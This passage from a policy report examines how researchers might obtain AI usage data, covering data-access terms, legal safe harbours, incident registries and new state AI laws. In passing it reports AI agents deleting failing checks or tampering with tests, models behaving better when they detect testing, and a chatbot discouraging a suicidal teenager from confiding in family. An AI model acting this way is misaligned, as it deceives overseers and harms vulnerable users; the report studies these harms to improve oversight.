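| Anthropic | Systems that infer a person's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons | Studies of how people feel while using AI |

Davidson and colleagues found no direct link for requesting OpenAI's approval. Zaman and Garimella exposed a danger to users by having a model guess people's gender and religion from their chats, but the second rule would seem to prevent researchers from repeating that test with an OpenAI model. Anthropic allowed the Oxford group in its pilot to use Claude to judge users' feelings. A team that did the same with donated chats might break Anthropic's terms unless it could show that its purpose was medical or related to safety.

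The companies can't exempt everyone who claims to be a researcher, because a careful test of whether a model will help with a cyberattack may look identical to a real attempt from the prompts alone. Davidson and colleagues propose a standard "Research Use" addendum, modelled on academic software licences, that would permit genuine research, including on sensitive topics, provided it has ethical oversight. Universities could meet that condition fairly easily, but journalists and small campaign groups often have no ethics board.

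Davidson and colleagues' comparison shows that these terms create legal uncertainty. It does not show how much research the terms have prevented, because the study did not interview researchers or measure how often companies enforce them.

### A legal safe harbour

A safe harbour is a law that protects people from liability if they meet certain conditions. It could protect researchers who test AI systems in good faith, and companies that share records with them. Strauss and colleagues think both groups probably need protection. A research addendum would cover only the researchers, and only at companies that chose to adopt it.

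Strauss and colleagues compare their proposal to American rules on suspicious bank transactions. Banks must report these transactions to the government, and the law protects them from civil lawsuits over reports they make in good faith. It also punishes banks that fail to report and anyone who misuses the information. A similar law for AI companies could remove one of their best reasons for refusing access.

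The comparison has an important weakness, because the reports banks file are so secret that banks may not even reveal that one exists, whereas researchers need to publish what they find. A law that protected an AI company from every claim based on shared data could also leave people injured by the company's chatbot without a remedy. A better law would protect a company that followed the privacy rules from lawsuits over sharing the records, but not from lawsuits over harm the records revealed. Companies would find this narrower protection less attractive, so the law might have to require them to share.

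### Why companies publish little about deployed systems

Strauss and colleagues also tried to measure what companies choose to study. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and six American universities, published between January 2020 and March 2025. They used an OpenAI model to identify 1,178 of the papers as research on safety and reliability. They divided credit by authorship, so a paper with four authors, two of them at OpenAI, counted as half a paper for OpenAI. This left 1,527 corporate papers and 3,578 academic ones.

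The researchers then searched titles and abstracts for words associated with eight high-risk subjects. Only 4% of corporate papers and 6% of academic papers matched. The table gives each count and its share of that group's papers.

| Subject | Corporate papers | Academic papers |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 9 (0.6%) | 53 (1.5%) |
| Misinformation | 8 (0.5%) | 53 (1.5%) |
| Hallucinations and coding errors | 24 (1.6%) | 28 (0.8%) |
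| Finance | 9 (0.6%) | 36 (1.0%) |
| Disclosure and auditing | 7 (0.5%) | 15 (0.4%) |
| Persuasion, sycophancy and addiction | 6 (0.4%) | 16 (0.4%) |
| Advertising and hiring | 5 (0.3%) | 16 (0.4%) |
| Copyright | 2 (0.1%) | 3 (0.1%) |

Strauss and colleagues mainly blame commercial incentives. They think companies avoid research that could hurt sales or attract regulators. They also blame a preoccupation with existential risk, which they think draws attention to the model and away from the products built on it.

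The figures only partly support the incentive explanation. Companies published proportionally less on medicine and misinformation, but twice as much as universities on hallucinations and coding errors, which are embarrassing and have already led to lawsuits. Perhaps companies are willing to publish on faults that customers want them to fix. The two groups' shares were about the same on persuasion and addiction, where a company might have most to hide, although the numbers are very small.

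Universities don't sell chatbots, but overall they did only slightly better than companies. Strauss and colleagues argue that academics lack the necessary data, for which the companies are partly responsible. But a medical school can test a chatbot's advice without seeing anyone's logs, so lack of access can't explain the whole research gap.

The keyword search is also a poor measure of research on deployed systems. It would count a paper that tested a model on exam questions for doctors if the abstract mentioned clinicians, even if no hospital had ever used the model, but it might miss a study of a million real conversations about homework. Strauss and colleagues left out system cards, the safety reports that companies release with new models, and could not count research that companies did not publish.

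Companies have published much more about real use since March 2025, including OpenAI's ChatGPT study and its *Signals* reports. These publications mostly describe what people do with AI and seldom examine the resulting harms. That pattern fits the incentive explanation better than the 4% figure does. A proper test of the explanation would compare the harms a company studies internally with those it publishes research on. An embedded evaluator with an employee's access could make that comparison, if the company allowed the results to be published.

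## Which access model suits which question about frontier AI

The kind of access researchers should ask for depends on what they want to find out. An evaluator working inside an AI company may see unreleased models but none of its customers' conversations. A researcher with a year of one person's donated chats can follow that person's use closely but can't tell how typical that person is.

### The seven cases compared

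In the table, the Australian hip registry represents the medical cases, and the row for the Digital Services Act (DSA) covers only Article 40(4), on non-public data.

| Case | Who chooses the question | Who draws the sample | Who sees individual records | Can outsiders calculate rates? | Who controls publication | What compels the data holder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHRP 2 driving study | Researchers | The study team, from volunteers | Licensed researchers, with face video only in an enclave | Yes | Researchers | The institute's contract |
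| Hip registry | The registry | No sample: almost every operation | Registry staff | Yes | The registry | Government backing, and manufacturers don't hold the data |
| Facebook partnerships | Academics, within Facebook's limits | Facebook | Mostly Facebook staff | Yes, if the data are complete | Academics | Nothing |
| DSA, Article 40(4) | Researchers, if they study a listed risk | The company, to a regulator's specification | Vetted researchers | Yes, if the request includes totals | Researchers | Law, backed by fines |
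| Public and donated chats | Researchers | Users, by choosing to share | Anyone, or the team that collects them | Only for people who shared | Researchers | Nothing, though Europeans have a right to copies of their data |
| Anthropic's pilot | Outside groups | Anthropic | No outsider | Yes, for common categories | Outside groups, after a limited review | Nothing |
| ChatGPT court order | Lawyers for both sides | The publishers, from OpenAI's list | The publishers' lawyers and experts | Yes, though the sample is in dispute | The court's protective order | A court |

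The driving study and the hip registry have produced the most dependable rates, and in both, the organisation holding the data had no product of its own to protect. Facebook and Anthropic let academics choose questions and publish their conclusions, but the companies drew the samples themselves. Facebook left half of its American users out of one dataset, and being free to publish did not help anyone notice.

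So far, no independent researcher has obtained AI usage data through legal compulsion. A court made OpenAI hand over 20 million conversations, but the recipients may use them only for a lawsuit. Article 40(4) is meant for research, but no researcher had received data under it by mid-September 2026.

Outsiders studying chatbots have also had to choose between reading conversations and calculating rates for ordinary use. Anyone can read the conversations in WildChat, but its users are unusual. Anthropic randomly sampled its consumer traffic, but outsiders couldn't read the samples. Only the court order gave outsiders the text of a very large sample of ordinary conversations. Researchers can study common uses without the text, but they need it to study rare harms.

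### What people use AI for

Aggregate data are enough to measure what share of AI use a subject accounts for, provided outsiders can choose the categories. In a random sample of 250,000 conversations, the estimate for a subject that makes up 2% of use has a margin of error of only about 0.05 percentage points. Noise added for privacy would barely change that figure.

Definitions cause much bigger differences. For example, OpenAI's and Rutgers University's figures for emotional conversations differ by more than a factor of two. OpenAI could apply Rutgers' categories to its own traffic to find out whether the users or the categories explain the gap. Giving academics the full text of millions of conversations would expose far more people and add little.

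The best arrangement for this question would be an expanded version of Anthropic's pilot, in which several companies run the same query. Each company should report what its filters removed, and an outside auditor should check how the company drew its sample. Donated chats and surveys would be a further check, because their errors come from different sources.

### How often a rare harm occurs

Suppose a chatbot wrongly tells someone to stop taking a prescribed medicine in one of every 100,000 conversations. A sample of 250,000, the size of each study in Anthropic's pilot, would contain 2.5 cases on average. The chance that it would contain none is e^−2.5, or about 8%.

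| Conversations in the sample | Expected cases | Chance of no cases | Typical error in the estimated rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250,000 | 2.5 | 8% | 63% |
| 1 million | 10 | 0.005% | 32% |
| 10 million | 100 | Practically zero | 10% |
| 20 million | 200 | Practically zero | 7% |

A researcher who found two cases in 250,000 conversations could conclude only that the true rate was probably between one in 35,000 and one in a million. If the company released a new model with half the error rate, a second sample of the same size would be very unlikely to show the improvement.

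The table also assumes that the researcher recognises every case. One person spending five minutes on each of 250,000 conversations would need more than ten years to read them all, so a classifier has to screen them first. A classifier that catches 90% of the real cases and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other conversations would find about two real cases and raise about 250 false alarms.

Fewer than one in 100 of the flagged conversations would contain the harm. Anyone who counted every flag as a real case would report a rate of about one in 1,000, which is 100 times too high.

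Subtracting the expected false alarms would not solve the problem, because no ordinary test of a classifier is precise enough to distinguish a false alarm rate of 0.1% from one of 0.11%. At 0.11%, the classifier would raise 275 false alarms instead of 250, and the 25 extra ones would far outnumber the two real cases.

Someone therefore has to read the flagged conversations. For the sample of 250,000, that would take about 21 hours. For 10 million conversations, it would take more than 800 hours, because the classifier would flag about 90 real cases and raise about 10,000 false alarms. A stronger model could check the flags first. If it kept 90% of the real cases and 2% of the false alarms, people would need to read only about 280 conversations.

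The researcher must also estimate how many cases the classifiers missed. One way is to add a few hundred known examples and count how many the classifiers catch, although invented examples may be easier to spot than real ones. Reading a random sample of unflagged conversations would not help, because only about one in a million would contain the harm.

Researchers can find some harms with much less reading. Software can find copied text by matching words, which is how the experts in the ChatGPT lawsuit could search 20 million conversations for a couple of dozen copied passages. Bad medical advice is harder to detect because the same sentence may be right for one patient and dangerous for another.

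Anthropic's Insights tool was not built to find rare cases. Anthropic merges groups that are too small to release, so two cases of dangerous advice might be hidden in a larger cluster about medicines.

The most suitable access model is a secure environment where approved outsiders run their own classifiers over a very large sample and read only the conversations those classifiers flag. In the smaller example, they would read about one conversation in 1,000. But the people in those conversations may be ill or in crisis, and they have more to lose from exposure than someone asking for a recipe. A company could reduce the risk by removing personal details before anyone reads the text, limiting the number of people with access, and asking users in advance whether they object.

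Laboratory tests would avoid that intrusion, but they are becoming a less reliable substitute. The Center for Humane Technology, an American non-profit that campaigns on the effects of technology, points out that leading models increasingly detect when they are being tested and may behave better as a result.

### Whether use changes people over months

Random samples of single conversations can't answer this question, because researchers have to follow the same people over time. The case of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, illustrates the problem. According to the Center for Humane Technology's account of the court filings, he began using ChatGPT for homework in late 2024 and gradually came to confide in it. ChatGPT mentioned suicide six times more often than he did, according to the filings, and discouraged him from talking to his family.

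The centre advised the family's legal team and has argued that ChatGPT contributed to his death, so it is not a neutral source on the cause. But its point about data is sound. A random sample might have included a homework session or one of the later conversations, but would not have shown how one led to the other.

A company can follow users over time and publish only aggregates, as Microsoft did with Bing Copilot. Doing this for outside researchers would require stronger privacy protection. Anthropic relies on drawing a new sample for each study to stop anyone from combining the results, and says it would reconsider the risk if it supported research that followed people over time.

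Logs also don't record whether someone has become lonelier or worse at their job. The best access model for studying these changes is therefore a panel of volunteers who donate their chat histories and answer the same questions every few months. The Center for Humane Technology wants researchers to be able to link conversations to demographic details, health scores and measures of loneliness, and to know whether features such as the chatbot's memory were switched on.

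Even a long panel would leave cause and effect unclear, because people may turn to a chatbot when they are already becoming lonely. Researchers could test this by switching off the chatbot's memory for a random half of the volunteers. They would need about 1,600 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a small difference in loneliness (a tenth of a standard deviation). If 30% dropped out, they would have to recruit about 4,500. That seems achievable, since Rutgers University found more than 70,000 people willing to share their chats.

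Volunteers would still differ from other users, as they did in the driving study, but the comparison between the two random groups would be fair. The absence of teenagers from adult panels is a bigger gap. A study that included them would need their parents' consent and a plan for responding if a conversation suggested that a child was in danger.

### What agents do inside businesses

None of the seven cases provides a ready-made model for studying agents at work. Anthropic left business customers out of its pilot, and Article 40 gives researchers no clear route to coding agents. Nicholas's 2024 report for the Center for Democracy & Technology on access to usage data excluded business services because of the trade secrets involved.

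The most promising approach combines two of the older cases. Researchers would recruit volunteer firms, much as the driving study recruited volunteers. As in the FDA's Sentinel network, each firm would keep its own records and run the researchers' program on them. The program could check whether the agent altered a test in each session and whether the firm reversed the change within 30 days, and the firm would share only the counts.

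At the payroll firm, this method could link the trace of the agent deleting a failing check to the later reversal in the code history, which the AI company couldn't do alone.

Suppose 40 firms each contribute 1,000 agent sessions a month. If agents tamper with tests in one session out of 200, the researchers would expect 200 cases a month, enough to compare types of task. They would expect only 0.4 cases a month of an accident that happens once in 100,000 sessions. A network of this size would suit research on fairly common misbehaviour, but studying rare accidents would require far more firms or a reporting system.

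Firms that volunteered would probably supervise their agents more carefully than most, so the results might look too good. They would also want something in return, such as a confidential comparison with other firms, as the hip registry already gives surgeons a comparison with their peers.

### Where the analogies break

Researchers could keep learning from the SHRP 2 recordings for years because drivers' eyes and reaction times had not changed, but AI companies can alter a model within weeks. A vetted researcher who waits 80 working days for a regulator's decision may receive data about a model that nobody uses any more. The regulator could avoid some of these delays by approving a question once and letting the researcher repeat it for each new version.

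Data volume is less of a problem in studying a chatbot, where the delay comes mostly from getting permission. It took years to identify a bad implant from the hip registry because surgeons fitted only a few hundred a year and the failures came slowly. In June 2025, people sent ChatGPT 10 million messages about every five and a half minutes.

A joint replacement registry also counts a clear outcome, whereas a chat usually ends with no record of whether the advice worked. Even a standard form would not help much unless someone followed up with the user.

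Sentinel combines the records of many insurers, so one insurer's refusal or mistake does limited damage. Only OpenAI holds the logs of ChatGPT, the most widely used chatbot, so a study of how people use AI will miss much of that use if OpenAI refuses to take part. Researchers also have no second copy of the logs to check OpenAI's answers against.

Consent is also harder to get for agent traces. Each driver in the SHRP 2 study agreed to be filmed, but the developer at the payroll firm could not consent for the clients' employees whose salaries appear in an agent trace. Removing the employees' names would still leave the firm's code and its clients' plans in the trace. This is the best argument for keeping traces where they are and running researchers' analyses there.

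Outsiders depend on an AI company more than the Facebook comparison suggests. Because chats are private, outsiders have much less to check the company's figures against than they do with Facebook, where many posts are public.

### The Center for Democracy & Technology's three options

In 2024, Nicholas proposed three ways to improve independent researchers' access to deployment data: data donation, transparency reports and direct access. At the time, ChatGPT was the only one of five leading chatbots that let users download their chats.

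Nicholas preferred that donation run through an official interface where users could send their chats to approved researchers and later withdraw permission. This would be easier for most people than finding an export button and uploading a file, and it could let them share less than their whole history. But it would let the company decide who counted as a researcher. Nicholas therefore wanted public criteria, project approval by neutral third parties, and no company veto over publication.

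As a backup, lawmakers would protect researchers who collect chats with users' permission through a browser extension. Facebook showed why researchers might need that protection in 2021, when it shut down a New York University project in which volunteers donated the political advertisements they saw. Facebook claimed that its privacy settlement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) required the shutdown. The FTC replied that it did not, and accused Facebook of using privacy "as a pretext to advance other aims". But browser extensions break when a company redesigns its website, and they work poorly with phone apps.

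Companies have since partly adopted the second option, transparency reports, by publishing regular usage figures. Nicholas also wanted outside experts to choose some of the questions, especially about health, finance and education. If someone fell seriously ill after following a chatbot's advice, for example, health officials could ask how many other people had sought advice about the same disease. The company could count those conversations, but Nicholas warned that some users might only be curious or testing the chatbot after seeing the news.

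Nicholas was least certain about direct access. No AI company was known to share usage data with outside researchers in 2024, and Nicholas recommended pilots to test whether the privacy methods worked. Two years later, Anthropic piloted a method Nicholas had listed, in which the company runs queries for researchers. The pilot suggests that the method can protect privacy, at least for ordinary questions and consumer accounts.

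These proposals are still sound, but most of them depend on companies' goodwill. Nicholas asked lawmakers to protect data donations and encourage better reports, but did not recommend forcing companies to open their logs. That caution made sense before anyone had tested the methods. Without such a requirement, though, a company could end its programme as easily as Meta closed CrowdTangle.

### A shared query system and a large donation panel

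In 2026 the Center for Humane Technology called for new, independent infrastructure for research on how AI affects people's thinking, emotions and relationships. It says that almost every researcher it has spoken to about this work has struggled to get suitable data. It proposes pursuing two routes.

AI companies would jointly build one system for research requests. Researchers could use it to send the same question to every company, without negotiating separate deals or needing personal contacts. This would make the companies' statistics comparable and researchers less dependent on any one company's approval.

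The centre cites Sentinel as a model and describes it as a system researchers can query, although Sentinel mainly serves the FDA and exists because Congress ordered it. The centre accepts that its own version would depend entirely on whether the leading companies wanted to take part. A company that expected to compare badly with its rivals would have good reason to stay out, so the system would probably need a law requiring companies to participate.

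The other route would bypass the companies. The centre imagines a larger and better-organised WildChat, with strong privacy tools and an easy way for people to donate their chats to researchers they trust. It compares this to UK Biobank, which follows the health of half a million volunteers and is open to approved researchers worldwide.

Biobank is a good model for studying change over time, because it keeps following the same people. It is a poor one for measuring how often a rare harm occurs, because people who had an alarming or shameful conversation might be the least willing to donate it. If half a million donors each had 200 conversations a year, the collection would grow by 100 million annually, which is easily large enough, but no sample size would correct for that unwillingness.

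The centre has not yet published a design. It is asking researchers which data they need. This is a sensible first step because a panel for studying loneliness would need different data from one for studying medical mistakes.

### An incident registry with usage totals

Another option is a standing registry of harmful events, similar to NHTSA's mandatory crash reports. Each company would report defined incidents, the model version involved, and the number of conversations or agent sessions with each model during the same period. These usage counts would be the equivalent of mileage figures, which NHTSA's reports lack.

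Suppose Company A reports 60 cases of a chatbot encouraging self-harm and Company B reports 30. If the registry also lists total conversations, 4 billion for Company A's chatbot and 1 billion for Company B's, readers can work out that Company A's rate is 15 cases per billion conversations, half of Company B's 30.

The totals would not correct for differences in how thoroughly companies look for incidents. Suppose two companies each have 1 billion conversations. One finds 80% of its incidents and reports 60, while the other finds 20% and reports 30. The second company had 150 incidents and the first had 75, but the reports make the second look twice as safe. A registry that ignored this would reward companies for monitoring less. Each company should also report how many conversations it screened and how well its classifiers performed on known cases, and an auditor should check a sample.

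The registry would also need a second source to catch missing cases, as the hip registry has. It could take reports from doctors, schools and business customers such as the payroll firm, then ask the AI company to find the matching logs.

AI companies could reasonably object that rivals could see from each model's usage totals which products were growing. The registry could keep exact totals confidential and publish only rates, or give totals in broad ranges. The argument that counting usage would be a burden is weaker, because companies that charge for use already measure it.

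Even a good registry would count only the harms its designers had defined. It would be most useful for recording serious, recognisable events and for detecting a sudden rise in reported harms after a new release. It could not replace open-ended research on conversations that nobody had thought to report.

### What the new AI laws require

Three American states have passed laws that set up incident reporting for frontier AI: the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53; the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*; and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

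| Law | Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | Who receives the report | First annual summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days after discovery | Office of Emergency Services | 2027 |
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours after the company has good reason to believe it occurred | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 2028 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 72 hours after the company has good reason to believe it occurred | The state emergency agency and the attorney general | 2029 |

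The reporting rules in these laws do not give researchers usage data or require companies to report usage totals. Members of the public can report an incident in all three states, but they cannot use public records laws to see the reports that companies file. The annual summaries will contain only anonymised and aggregated information. Before releasing a model, companies must publish its intended uses, which may differ greatly from how people use it.

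The laws also define incidents so narrowly that the summaries may contain little. All three cover stolen model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or loss of control, but only if someone is hurt or killed. They also cover harm from a "catastrophic risk", meaning a risk that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, and cases where a model deceives its developer in a way that makes such a catastrophe more likely. The payroll error would not qualify, and a chatbot's role in one person's suicide probably would not either.

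California's legislature justified the secrecy by saying that details of an incident could threaten public safety or hamper the response to it. That is a good reason for withholding instructions for a cyberattack, but not for withholding the number of conversations a company handled that month.

Illinois goes furthest in letting outsiders inspect company records. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, it was the first state to require independent safety audits. From 2028, large developers must hire an auditor every year and provide all the material reasonably necessary to check whether they comply with the law's rules on safety frameworks. That might include some deployment data. But the company chooses and pays the auditor, can forbid note-taking or copying, and publishes the report with redactions. The law also doesn't give access to academics studying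 other questions.

The EU's AI Act covers less extreme events. Hannes Snellman's *Post-market monitoring, information sharing, market surveillance* explains that a serious incident can be a death or serious harm to someone's health, so one victim may be enough. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, reports on the most capable general-purpose models should also include any relevant patterns the company has found while monitoring its product, such as data on near misses.

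But these reports go to the authorities. From 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission can also demand information and access to models. It could use these powers to obtain usage totals for an investigation, but researchers would have no right to see them, so in Europe they still have to rely on the DSA.

New York may be the easiest place in the United States to add usage totals to incident reports. The RAISE Act lets the new office consider further reporting or publication requirements that would improve safety and transparency. The office could try to require each large developer to report the number of conversations and agent sessions it handles each month alongside its incidents, though a company might challenge that in court as going beyond what the law allows. Large developers will also pay the office's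 running costs, as Australia's orthopaedic industry helps fund the hip registry.
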